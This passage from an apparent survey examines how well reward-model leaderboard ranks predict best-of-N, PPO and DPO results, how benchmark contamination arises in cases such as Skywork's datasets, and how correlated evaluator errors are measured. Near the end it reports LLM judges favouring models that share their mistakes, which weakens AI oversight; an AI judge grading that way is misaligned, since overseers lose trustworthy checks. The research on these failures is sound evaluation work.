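A high general rank may also mean little when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers in which only one meets a particular user's wishes. On these pairs, the older InternLM2-7B-reward beat Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in Malik and colleagues' table, in two of three subject areas.

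The figures Ma and colleagues report don't support their description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of later results. The benchmark's ranking of six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-16 results and 0.37 with their ranking by PPO results. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure rests on roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the figure for each model precise but doesn't increase the number of models being compared.

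### Rank and reinforcement learning

Ranks predict much less when the reward model is used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT and using the same prompts, then averaged each trained policy's results on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
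|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score is a warning, since the worst of the deliberately weak reward models made the policy 16 points worse. Above a score of about 50, however, the results level off. The nine reward models in the top row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

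The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at best-of-16 selection but among the worst for PPO training. The one that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 improved the policy by 0.4 points, while a model that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Without the three deliberately weak models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72.

Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in lineage. Their three top-scoring reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The Instruct and Tulu models come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE also rated the three reward models highly, so checking those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem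 either.

The researchers therefore advise developers to reuse the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of the model itself. A team would use the same preference data and training method but start from a copy of its own policy. This keeps most of what a team can learn from the leaderboard about good data and methods, but it gives up much of the saving that a public reward model offers.

The advice rests on one policy and three mismatched reward models, so it may not hold everywhere. Malik and colleagues also tested only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is awkward to program. Most other combinations a user might try remain untested. But the result is a serious problem for users who download whichever model ranks first, because a public reward model will seldom share its lineage with every policy it trains.

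### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. PPO and similar methods raise the probability of an answer according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score. Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, and a reward model scores them 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, in the correct order. The best answer beats the average by 0.015. Another reward model scores them 3, 2, 0 and 1, with the two worst answers in the wrong order. It is less accurate, but the best answer now beats the average by 1.5, so the update towards it is a hundred times stronger.

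Razin, Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that a policy is likely to produce, training is very slow, however accurately it ranks them. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse than a less accurate one with more widely spread scores. They also showed that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and almost equal scores to another's, so no single leaderboard rank can be right for both policies.

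Some training methods rescale the scores for each prompt, which magnifies small differences and any noise in scores that are nearly equal.

Some mistakes do no harm at all, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (published in April 2026) works this out for a simplified policy in which raising the probability of one answer has no direct effect on similar answers. The push on an answer is then

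push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Take three possible answers whose true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The final column shows what happens if the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well:

| Answer | Probability | True score | Push with true scores | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | 0.372 | −0.006 |
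| Bad | 69% | −1 | −0.386 | −0.014 |

Training on the true scores pushes the mediocre answer up 26 times as strongly as the excellent one, because the policy produces it more often. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average score is then close to 0.8, so the excellent answer is hardly better than average and progress nearly stops. The paper proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. Training on the scores with the error makes only the excellent answer more likely.

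Standard accuracy counts all of a reward model's errors equally, but some do more harm than others. An error is harmless if the policy almost never gives the answer in question. It also usually does no harm if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, since the policy moves away from such answers anyway. The dangerous errors are high scores for bad answers, though even a middling score can hold the policy back if the bad answer is common.

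Real language models are more complicated, because learning one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The same paper therefore tested the idea in its 156 training runs, using ArmoRM's scores as true quality. The researchers devised a measure that doesn't count a wrong order as an error when every worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some policies. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts gave similar results.

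*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already reached much the same view, through experiments that used one reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Accuracy correlated positively but weakly with the quality of the trained policy, and policies trained with equally accurate reward models differed greatly. How accuracy was measured also affected how well it predicted policy quality.

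### Rank and the preparation of training data

Labelling data falls between selection and reinforcement learning, because the reward model picks from a fixed set of responses and training comes afterwards. The main test is the September 2024 experiment in which Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each label responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They put the nine language models trained on those labels on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

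The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, produced a language model with an Arena score of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original, a gap that corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine reward models produced language models that scored slightly lower than the original, though within the margin of error. Two of those four were Skywork models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Among these leading models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results.

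The researchers' own benchmark, PPE, had a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. With only nine models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and subjects, so the winner's curse applies here too. Among twenty measures unrelated to the final scores, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with nine results by chance. The same doubt applies to the finding that RewardBench did badly.

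Lineage didn't decide the outcome here. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different family, raised the language model's score by 26 points, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B lowered it by 2. The contrast with PPO may arise because Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs without using the reward model to score the policy's new answers.

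Filtering a whole dataset by score also depends on comparisons across prompts, which the usual leaderboards don't test. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave a model's benchmark accuracy unchanged but could fill the dataset with responses to that prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to select 30% of the responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would have averaged 2.83, and a perfect one 3.73. The reward models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, which is roughly half of the possible gain over random selection.

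The researchers attributed no more than 0.06 points of the other half to errors in ordering responses within a prompt. The remaining 0.36 to 0.48 points came from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. A reward model with a perfect benchmark score could still have caused nearly all of this loss.

They also changed the scores on purpose. For each prompt, they subtracted the reward model's average score on a separate set of responses from every candidate's score. This can't affect benchmark accuracy, because it shifts the scores of all the candidates for a prompt by the same amount. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, sixth in Malik and colleagues' table, lost the most.

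Another experiment compared small reward models trained on the same data with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. The larger model trained without the term ordered responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

These results depend on real differences in human ratings between prompts. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings is between prompts, compared with almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. HelpSteer has only one annotator per response, so some of the differences between prompts may reflect how strict or lenient the annotators were. Choosing among nine evaluators by the quality of the data they had selected on a separate set of prompts, instead of by accuracy, gained only 0.04 points. Accuracy is therefore a passable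 guide for choosing an evaluator to select data, even though it doesn't measure the larger source of error.

### Rank and the grading of language models

As the Skywork and Eurus results showed, accuracy on single answers is a poor guide to how well a reward model ranks finished language models. In a more extreme case from LMArena, NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that uses only length, agreed with human voters on 59.8% of comparisons for hard prompts, compared with 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. But when LMArena used each to rank 20 language models, Nemotron's ranking correlated with the voters' ranking at 0.86, and the baseline's at 0.34.

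The baseline makes the same mistake every time, so it favours any language model that writes long answers, and averaging over thousands of answers doesn't remove that bias. Nemotron's mistakes must have favoured particular language models much less. A leaderboard that counts correct pairs can't distinguish these two kinds of error. A user who needs a grader should look for results on ranking language models, which PPE reports separately.

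### What a high rank leaves out

A reward model can do well on everything in a benchmark and still have faults that the benchmark doesn't cover. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested for one such fault, social bias, in 24 models with published RewardBench scores. One of its tests, StereoSet, offers two continuations of a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time.

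Models with higher RewardBench scores were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance. Of the wider study's 16 models trained specifically as reward models, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes and none clearly preferred the opposite.

An overall figure would have hidden this. The popular Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the stereotype higher in 51% of all pairs, which looks almost neutral, but the rate was 64% for gender, 58% for professions, 43% for race and 40% for religion.

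Different tests of the same bias can disagree. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on the WinoGender test, but it chose the gender stereotype in about two thirds of the StereoSet pairs. Prompt wording also changed some results considerably, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

Even the favourable results for race and religion may have little to do with rank. The correlations disappeared when the researchers compared models only within the same base-model family. Some families both score higher on RewardBench and avoid these stereotypes more, so a user would learn more from a reward model's family than from its leaderboard position. The study scored fixed texts and trained no policies, so it does not show how much of the bias would reach a finished chatbot.

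### When to rely on a rank

A higher rank is good evidence that a reward model is better for best-of-N selection, provided that the gap in scores is larger than chance would explain and the benchmark covers similar tasks. The same is true of rejection sampling that keeps the best response to each prompt, since the reward model makes the same choice there. For filtering across prompts, a high rank suggests that the model is useful but doesn't show whether its scores are comparable from one prompt to another.

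For reinforcement learning, a user can use rank to rule out very weak reward models, but should choose among the rest by how well they suit the policy. For labelling, there is too little evidence to justify preferring the first-ranked model to the fifth. For grading finished language models, the usual accuracy ranking is nearly irrelevant, and users need a separate ranking test.

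## How test data leaks into reward models

A rank is only useful if the score behind it reflects ability, and contamination weakens that link. Contamination is an overlap between a benchmark and the data that shaped a model tested on it, which raises the score without raising the ability. Suppose that a share c of the benchmark's items have leaked, and that the model gets a share a of new items right and a share m of leaked ones. Then

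score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

If a reward model is 80% accurate on new items and has memorised a tenth of the test, it scores 82%. The two extra points can move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, that also occur in the benchmark. How well this works depends on what has leaked.

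### Forms of contamination

In the mildest leak, only the prompts overlap. A benchmark question appears in the training data with different responses, so the reward model is trained on the topic but not on which of the benchmark's own responses is better. The score may rise only slightly, and can even fall if the training labels reward different qualities from the benchmark's labels. Word matching finds these prompts unless they have been reworded.

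Leaking whole pairs is much worse. If the training data contain the prompt, both responses and the label, the reward model can memorise which response was preferred, and m approaches 100%. Word matching catches exact copies but can miss paraphrases. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as clean training data from the same domain.

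A reward model can also learn an answer template, a formatting feature that accompanies the right answer. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the better response puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the worse one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that preferred boxes would get all these pairs right without doing any mathematics. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Word matching would miss a template like this because it contains no long run of fixed words.

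A reward model can be exposed to test data before its own training begins, because its base model may have been trained on the benchmark or on the websites and datasets that supplied the benchmark's questions. The effect is hard to predict, since the base model may have been trained on the text without the labels. Searching the preference data can't reveal this exposure, and a team that builds on someone else's base model usually has no access to the earlier training data.

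In the last form of leakage, the same language model, or a closely related one, labels both the benchmark and the training data, so a reward model raises its score by copying the labeller's mistakes, even if the two datasets share no text. If the labeller is wrong on 10% of the benchmark's pairs, a perfect reward model would score 90%, while one that had learned all the labeller's mistakes would score 100%. GPT-4 labelled RMB, for example, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as one of the annotators for its training data. It is unclear how much this adds to real scores.

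### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

In September 2024, Skywork AI released a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, now known as v0.1, and a reward model trained on it that took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, then found that many of the dataset's prompts were also in the benchmark.

Lambert published the evidence in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* (2024), along with a script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. In the Magpie method, researchers give a language model an empty chat template, and the model makes up a user's question and then answers it. Such questions should be new, so Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model was reproducing them. Some of the overlap was older, because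 RewardBench had taken prompts from sources that drew on popular training sets.

The script matched 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Of these, 233 were mathematics problems and 297 were coding problems. In *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the developers reported 5,402 matching prompts on the training side. They removed the affected Magpie Ultra pairs, released the rest as v0.2 and retrained both of their reward models. The RewardBench scores were:

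| Section | Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B, v0.1 | Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both models scored higher after the data cleaning, on average and in Reasoning, which contains the mathematics and coding problems. If the overlap had inflated their scores, cleaning should have lowered them, especially in Reasoning. The likely reason they rose instead is that mostly prompts had leaked. Llama had generated new responses to them, and another reward model, ArmoRM, had selected between those responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences different from those that RewardBench tests.

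The comparison has some weaknesses. The gains in the average are about as large as the standard error of a RewardBench score, and the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop. In addition, 460 RewardBench prompts still matched something in v0.2. But when the team removed every matching pair and trained again, the scores hardly changed, and there is no sign that the overlap put Skywork in first place.

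Other datasets had the same problem as Skywork's. The same script found 15,349 overlapping prompts in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar, two public datasets used to train many of the reward models on the leaderboard. One leak can therefore affect the scores of many models from different teams.

### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

The second generation of Skywork reward models, released in July 2025, led to a more serious dispute. The flagship, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven tests its developers used, often by a wide margin. Zhilin Wang questioned the results that same month in a blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*.

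Wang had several reasons for doubt. Skywork had not released the training data. The flagship did well on tests whose results barely correlate with one another, and its developers had not yet shown that it could train a good policy. It also did surprisingly well on JudgeBench, whose questions are hard enough to favour models that reason at length. On the knowledge questions, Skywork reported 79.9% for the flagship and 67.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort. However, this comparison overstates the reward model's advantage because JudgeBench scores LLM judges more strictly.

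Wang also suspected leakage through the base model, because Llama 3.1 8B produced better reward models than the newer Qwen3 8B. With the same preference data, Llama led by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench in Skywork's results. The post gives these gaps as 13.4 and 10 points, but those figures compare Qwen3 with the flagship, which had extra data. Even the smaller gaps are large, but a better match between Llama and the preference data could also explain them.

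Wang then devised a test that didn't require the training data. The prompts for JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer once, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

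| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The flagship went from 124 correct answers to 103, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the loss of 21. Because Wang scored the same pairs twice, the uncertainty depends on how many verdicts changed. Even if 31 verdicts had become wrong and 10 had become right, the standard error would be about √41, or 6.4 answers, which is less than a third of the loss.

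It is less certain that the flagship relied on the template more than its siblings did. The standard V2 model built on Llama lost 7 answers, 14 fewer than the flagship. Wang published only the totals, which don't show how many verdicts changed from wrong to right. If ten had in each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 answers, too large to rule out chance. If none had, it would be about 5, and the difference would be significant. Small differences in how people run the test also matter, since Skywork's own figure for the standard model on these pairs is 76.6%, three answers higher than Wang's.

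### What could explain the drop

All five models lost accuracy, so a leak probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The repeated letters may make the final answer easier to find. Reward models are also generally sensitive to harmless changes. Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and putting quotation marks around the text, and found large drops across ten leading reward models. The most accurate of the seven that output a plain score lost its lead under 18 of the changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) links such failures to superficial formatting cues in the training data.

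The flagship's additional training data may explain its extra loss. Exposure through the base model can't, because three of the siblings also come from Llama 3.1 8B and lost much less. Unlike its siblings, the flagship also learned from some of the roughly 14 million pairs that Skywork's filtering had discarded, with their labels reversed. Some of these pairs may have resembled JudgeBench items, or they may have made the model more dependent on format in general. Liu and colleagues warn that the relabelled pairs may be noisy.

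Wang's result is good evidence that the flagship's lead on these questions depended on the template, since the standard model did slightly better when the template was removed. It doesn't show that JudgeBench pairs were in the training data, and Wang calls contamination possible but not definite. A sharper test would add the same instruction to new questions. If the flagship's accuracy rose there too, it would have learned the template rather than the JudgeBench pairs.

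Wang also has a stake in the dispute. NVIDIA's staff profile, *Zhilin Wang*, describes Wang as a senior applied scientist, and Wang is the first author of a paper that introduced a rival preference dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported that reward models trained on this dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier reward models. Skywork's flagship beat both results within about two months. Wang's stake is a reason for someone independent to repeat the test, which would be easy because the reward models and JudgeBench are public.

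### The Skywork team's evidence

Liu and colleagues describe two checks for contamination. They first used Lambert's script to remove every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the prompts and both responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words and used a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to review the matches. The model classified all the new matches as harmless common phrases.

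JudgeBench's instruction is longer than 13 words, so the first filter, if it worked as described, would have removed any pair containing it word for word. In that case, the flagship must have learned the pattern from reworded text or from a more general tendency. Neither search would reliably catch a paraphrase. Wang points out that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." for "A)", can defeat word matching. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models, which can easily produce such variants.

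A later version of the paper also answers the complaint that nobody had tested the reward models in training. The team trained policies with different Skywork reward models and averaged their results on four chat benchmarks:

| Starting language model | After instruction training only | With Skywork's earlier Gemma 2 27B reward model | With V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 34.4 | 40.9 |
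| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 49.0 | 52.3 |

Both policies trained with the V2 model slightly outscored the official chat versions of the same language models. In a separate test, the V2 model matched human judgements on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

These results make it hard to believe that the V2 model's benchmark scores come only from leaked data. But the team ran the tests itself, and the human judgements come from an internal dataset that outsiders can't inspect. The appendix also leaves out the flagship, the one model with the unusually large drop. Wang's most worrying result doesn't apply directly to Apertus, which used the standard V2 model.

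RewardBench 2 provides some outside evidence, because it appeared only a month before the V2 models and most of its prompts were new. The standard V2 model beat INF-ORM-70B, the best earlier open reward model by average score, by 7.6 points on this test. Its lead was between 9.8 and 19.0 points on PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose answers had been public since 2024. The smaller lead on the newer test could reflect some leakage from the older ones, but the tests also differ in difficulty and subject. The 7.6-point lead still suggests that much of the improvement is real.

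### The market for lemons

Wang argues more broadly that leaderboards reward developers for keeping their training data closed. The argument draws on economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of how hidden quality can ruin a market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000, and half are "lemons" worth $5,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only the lemons remain and the price falls to $5,000.

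Reward models attract attention through their benchmark scores, which serve as a proxy for quality. Anyone can search published training data for test items, so a developer who releases it has little to gain from cheating, while one who releases only the finished model is less likely to be caught. If the leaderboard treats their scores alike, the open developer is at a disadvantage and may eventually stop competing.

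Skywork's history illustrates the incentive to withhold training data, whatever the company's own reasons were. Its first dataset was public, so Lambert could find the overlap with test data, and the leaderboard then flagged models known to have trained on the dataset. The V2 data were not public when Wang wrote, so nobody outside the company could run the same search.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect because anyone can download a reward model and test it before relying on it. Not knowing a model's quality does harm mainly when users skip that test, as the Apertus team appears to have done. Wang identifies a real incentive but gives no example of an open developer who has left the field, and the prediction about who will leave remains untested.

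### Detecting leaks

Developers who have access to the training data can check for more than matching words. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small language model, also searched the model's fine-tuning data for examples similar in meaning to a benchmark item. It counted an example as contaminated only if the example also tested the same thing as the benchmark item, to avoid discarding every question on a common topic.

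Without access to the training data, researchers must look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes several methods for language models in general. Some try to make the model reproduce test items, and others check whether it treats familiar text differently from new text. One method, CoDeC, measures how the model's confidence changes after it is given other examples from the same dataset. None of these methods was designed for reward models, and some can't easily be transferred because a standard reward model doesn't generate text or assign a probability to each word.

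Contamination is hard to detect even in language models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) exposed models to half the questions in each benchmark and tested whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. It reports that reinforcement learning conceals the contamination, which is a particular concern for LLM judges trained this way. The same design would suit reward models, since a researcher who knows which pairs leaked can measure how often a test like Wang's is correct.

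### Remedies

The simplest protection against leakage is to test on unseen prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common language model tests. But the benchmark is public, so its prompts can enter the training data of later models, a problem Pan and colleagues point out for fixed benchmarks in general. A high score from a model trained before the benchmark's release is therefore better evidence than the same score from a model trained a year later.

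Benchmark makers can also add a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter the test out of their training data. This works only if developers want to avoid contamination, and it fails when somebody copies or paraphrases an item without the string. Hiding the labels offers little protection for a test made of pairs, because a strong language model can guess most of the labels.

Flagging contaminated models has a different drawback, because it mostly catches developers who are open about their data. The MRMBench leaderboard from *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) has this problem, since it leaves out reward models known to have trained on similar data. Wang would instead label every entry as open-source, open-weight or closed-source. The labels would show which scores outsiders can check, and a developer couldn't avoid them by hiding its data, though they wouldn't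 detect a leak.

A private test set gives stronger protection. It suits public reward models because the organiser can download and run them without showing anyone the prompts, whereas testing a commercial LLM judge means sending the prompts to the company that runs it. However, users must trust an organiser whose test they can't inspect, and developers can still learn from repeated scores unless the organiser limits submissions. Wang's most ambitious proposal, to train the same language model with every reward model and compare the results, would test usefulness more directly but require far more compute.

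A team that only needs to choose a reward model can make a small private test from its own prompts. With 400 new pairs, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 2 points, so the test can reveal a public score that is ten points too high, but not one that is only two points too high.

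## What correlated error is and how it is measured

A private test measures how often one reward model is wrong, but not whether another would be wrong on the same items. To find that out, researchers have to compare the evaluators' verdicts item by item. This matters to a team that adds a second evaluator as a check, and to anyone who hopes that teams with different evaluators will make different mistakes.

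### Agreement, correlated error and joint failure

Two accurate reward models agree often even when their errors are independent, so high agreement is not evidence that they share mistakes. If two models with independent errors each pick the better response in 90% of pairs, both are right on 81% of pairs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two models with independent errors that are each right half the time agree on only 50%.

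Correlated error means that two evaluators are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates imply. Joint failure means that every evaluator in a set is wrong on the same item. The table shows two ways in which two reward models could each get 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
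| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement | 82% | 90% |

Agreement is only 8 points higher in the second column, but joint failures are five times as common. If a team uses the second model to check the first, disagreements will flag 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes when the errors are independent, but only 50 when they are correlated.

### The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation between two evaluators' records, where each record has a 1 for an error and a 0 for a correct verdict. If the evaluators' error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

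φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √(e₁ × (1 − e₁) × e₂ × (1 − e₂))

In the first column φ is 0, because both models are wrong on the same 1% of pairs, which is the share expected by chance. In the second column φ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44.

φ can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. If one evaluator is wrong on 10% of items and the other on 20%, φ can't exceed 0.67, even when the weaker evaluator repeats every one of the stronger one's mistakes. A moderate φ between a strong and a weak evaluator can therefore hide the fact that the weak one is useless as a check on the strong one.

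### The effective number of judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts φ into a number of judges with a formula from survey research. If the errors of k judges all have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of φ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × φ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

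effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

When φ is 0.44, two judges provide as much information as 1.39 independent ones, and nine provide as much as 1.99. Adding more judges can never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/φ, which is 2.27 here.

The formula assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. It also describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote.

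### Chance-adjusted similarity

Another approach starts from agreement and removes the part that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the correlated reward models above, this gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The result equals φ when two evaluators have the same error rate and each verdict is either right or wrong.

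Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend the measure to multiple-choice questions. A simple right/wrong record treats two wrong answers as agreement even if the models chose different options. Their measure counts only matching options, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement for questions with m options is

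p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models at 70% on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative score means that they agree less.

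### The co-failure rate

The co-failure rate is the share of items on which every evaluator in a set is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues' measure of outcome homogenisation, H, divides this rate by the value that chance predicts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the rate itself, because it limits what a group can achieve. Any method that outputs one of the members' answers, such as a vote or a rule for choosing which member to trust, is right on at most

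1 − co-failure rate

of the items. If every reward model prefers the worse of two responses, so does their average. With three or more responses, an average can escape the limit. One reward model might score three responses 5, 4 and 0, and another might score them 0, 4 and 5. If the middle response is the best, both models choose wrongly, but the average chooses correctly.

Pairwise correlations don't determine the co-failure rate. Take three judges, each wrong on half of the items, with any two wrong together on a quarter of them, exactly as chance predicts. The following patterns all fit that description:

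| Pattern | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only in twos | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Full independence | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Errors alone or all together | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

φ is 0 for every pair of judges in every row, and the effective number of judges is always 3. Yet all three judges fail together on none of the items, an eighth of them or a quarter of them. Chen uses the first and last patterns to prove that no statistic computed from pairs can identify the co-failure rate.

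The last row has the most joint failures but also the most accurate majority, so the right measure depends on how a team combines its evaluators. A team that takes a majority vote needs to know how often most evaluators are wrong, while one that sends disagreements to a person needs to know how often all of them are wrong, because nobody will review those items.

### Evidence from question answering

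The largest studies cover language models that answer questions, not models that judge answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published records of 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models answering another 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with the 12.7% and 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time.

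This measure shows that models make the same kinds of mistakes, but not how often two models are wrong at once. It is also uninformative for reward models tested on pairs of responses, because each pair has only one wrong choice, so the figure would always be 100%. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others.

In another test, 20 language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers measured the models' errors against their own ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

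Goel and colleagues measured similarity among 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in all three of their datasets.

Both teams also tested using one of these models to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice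 version (51% to 41%).

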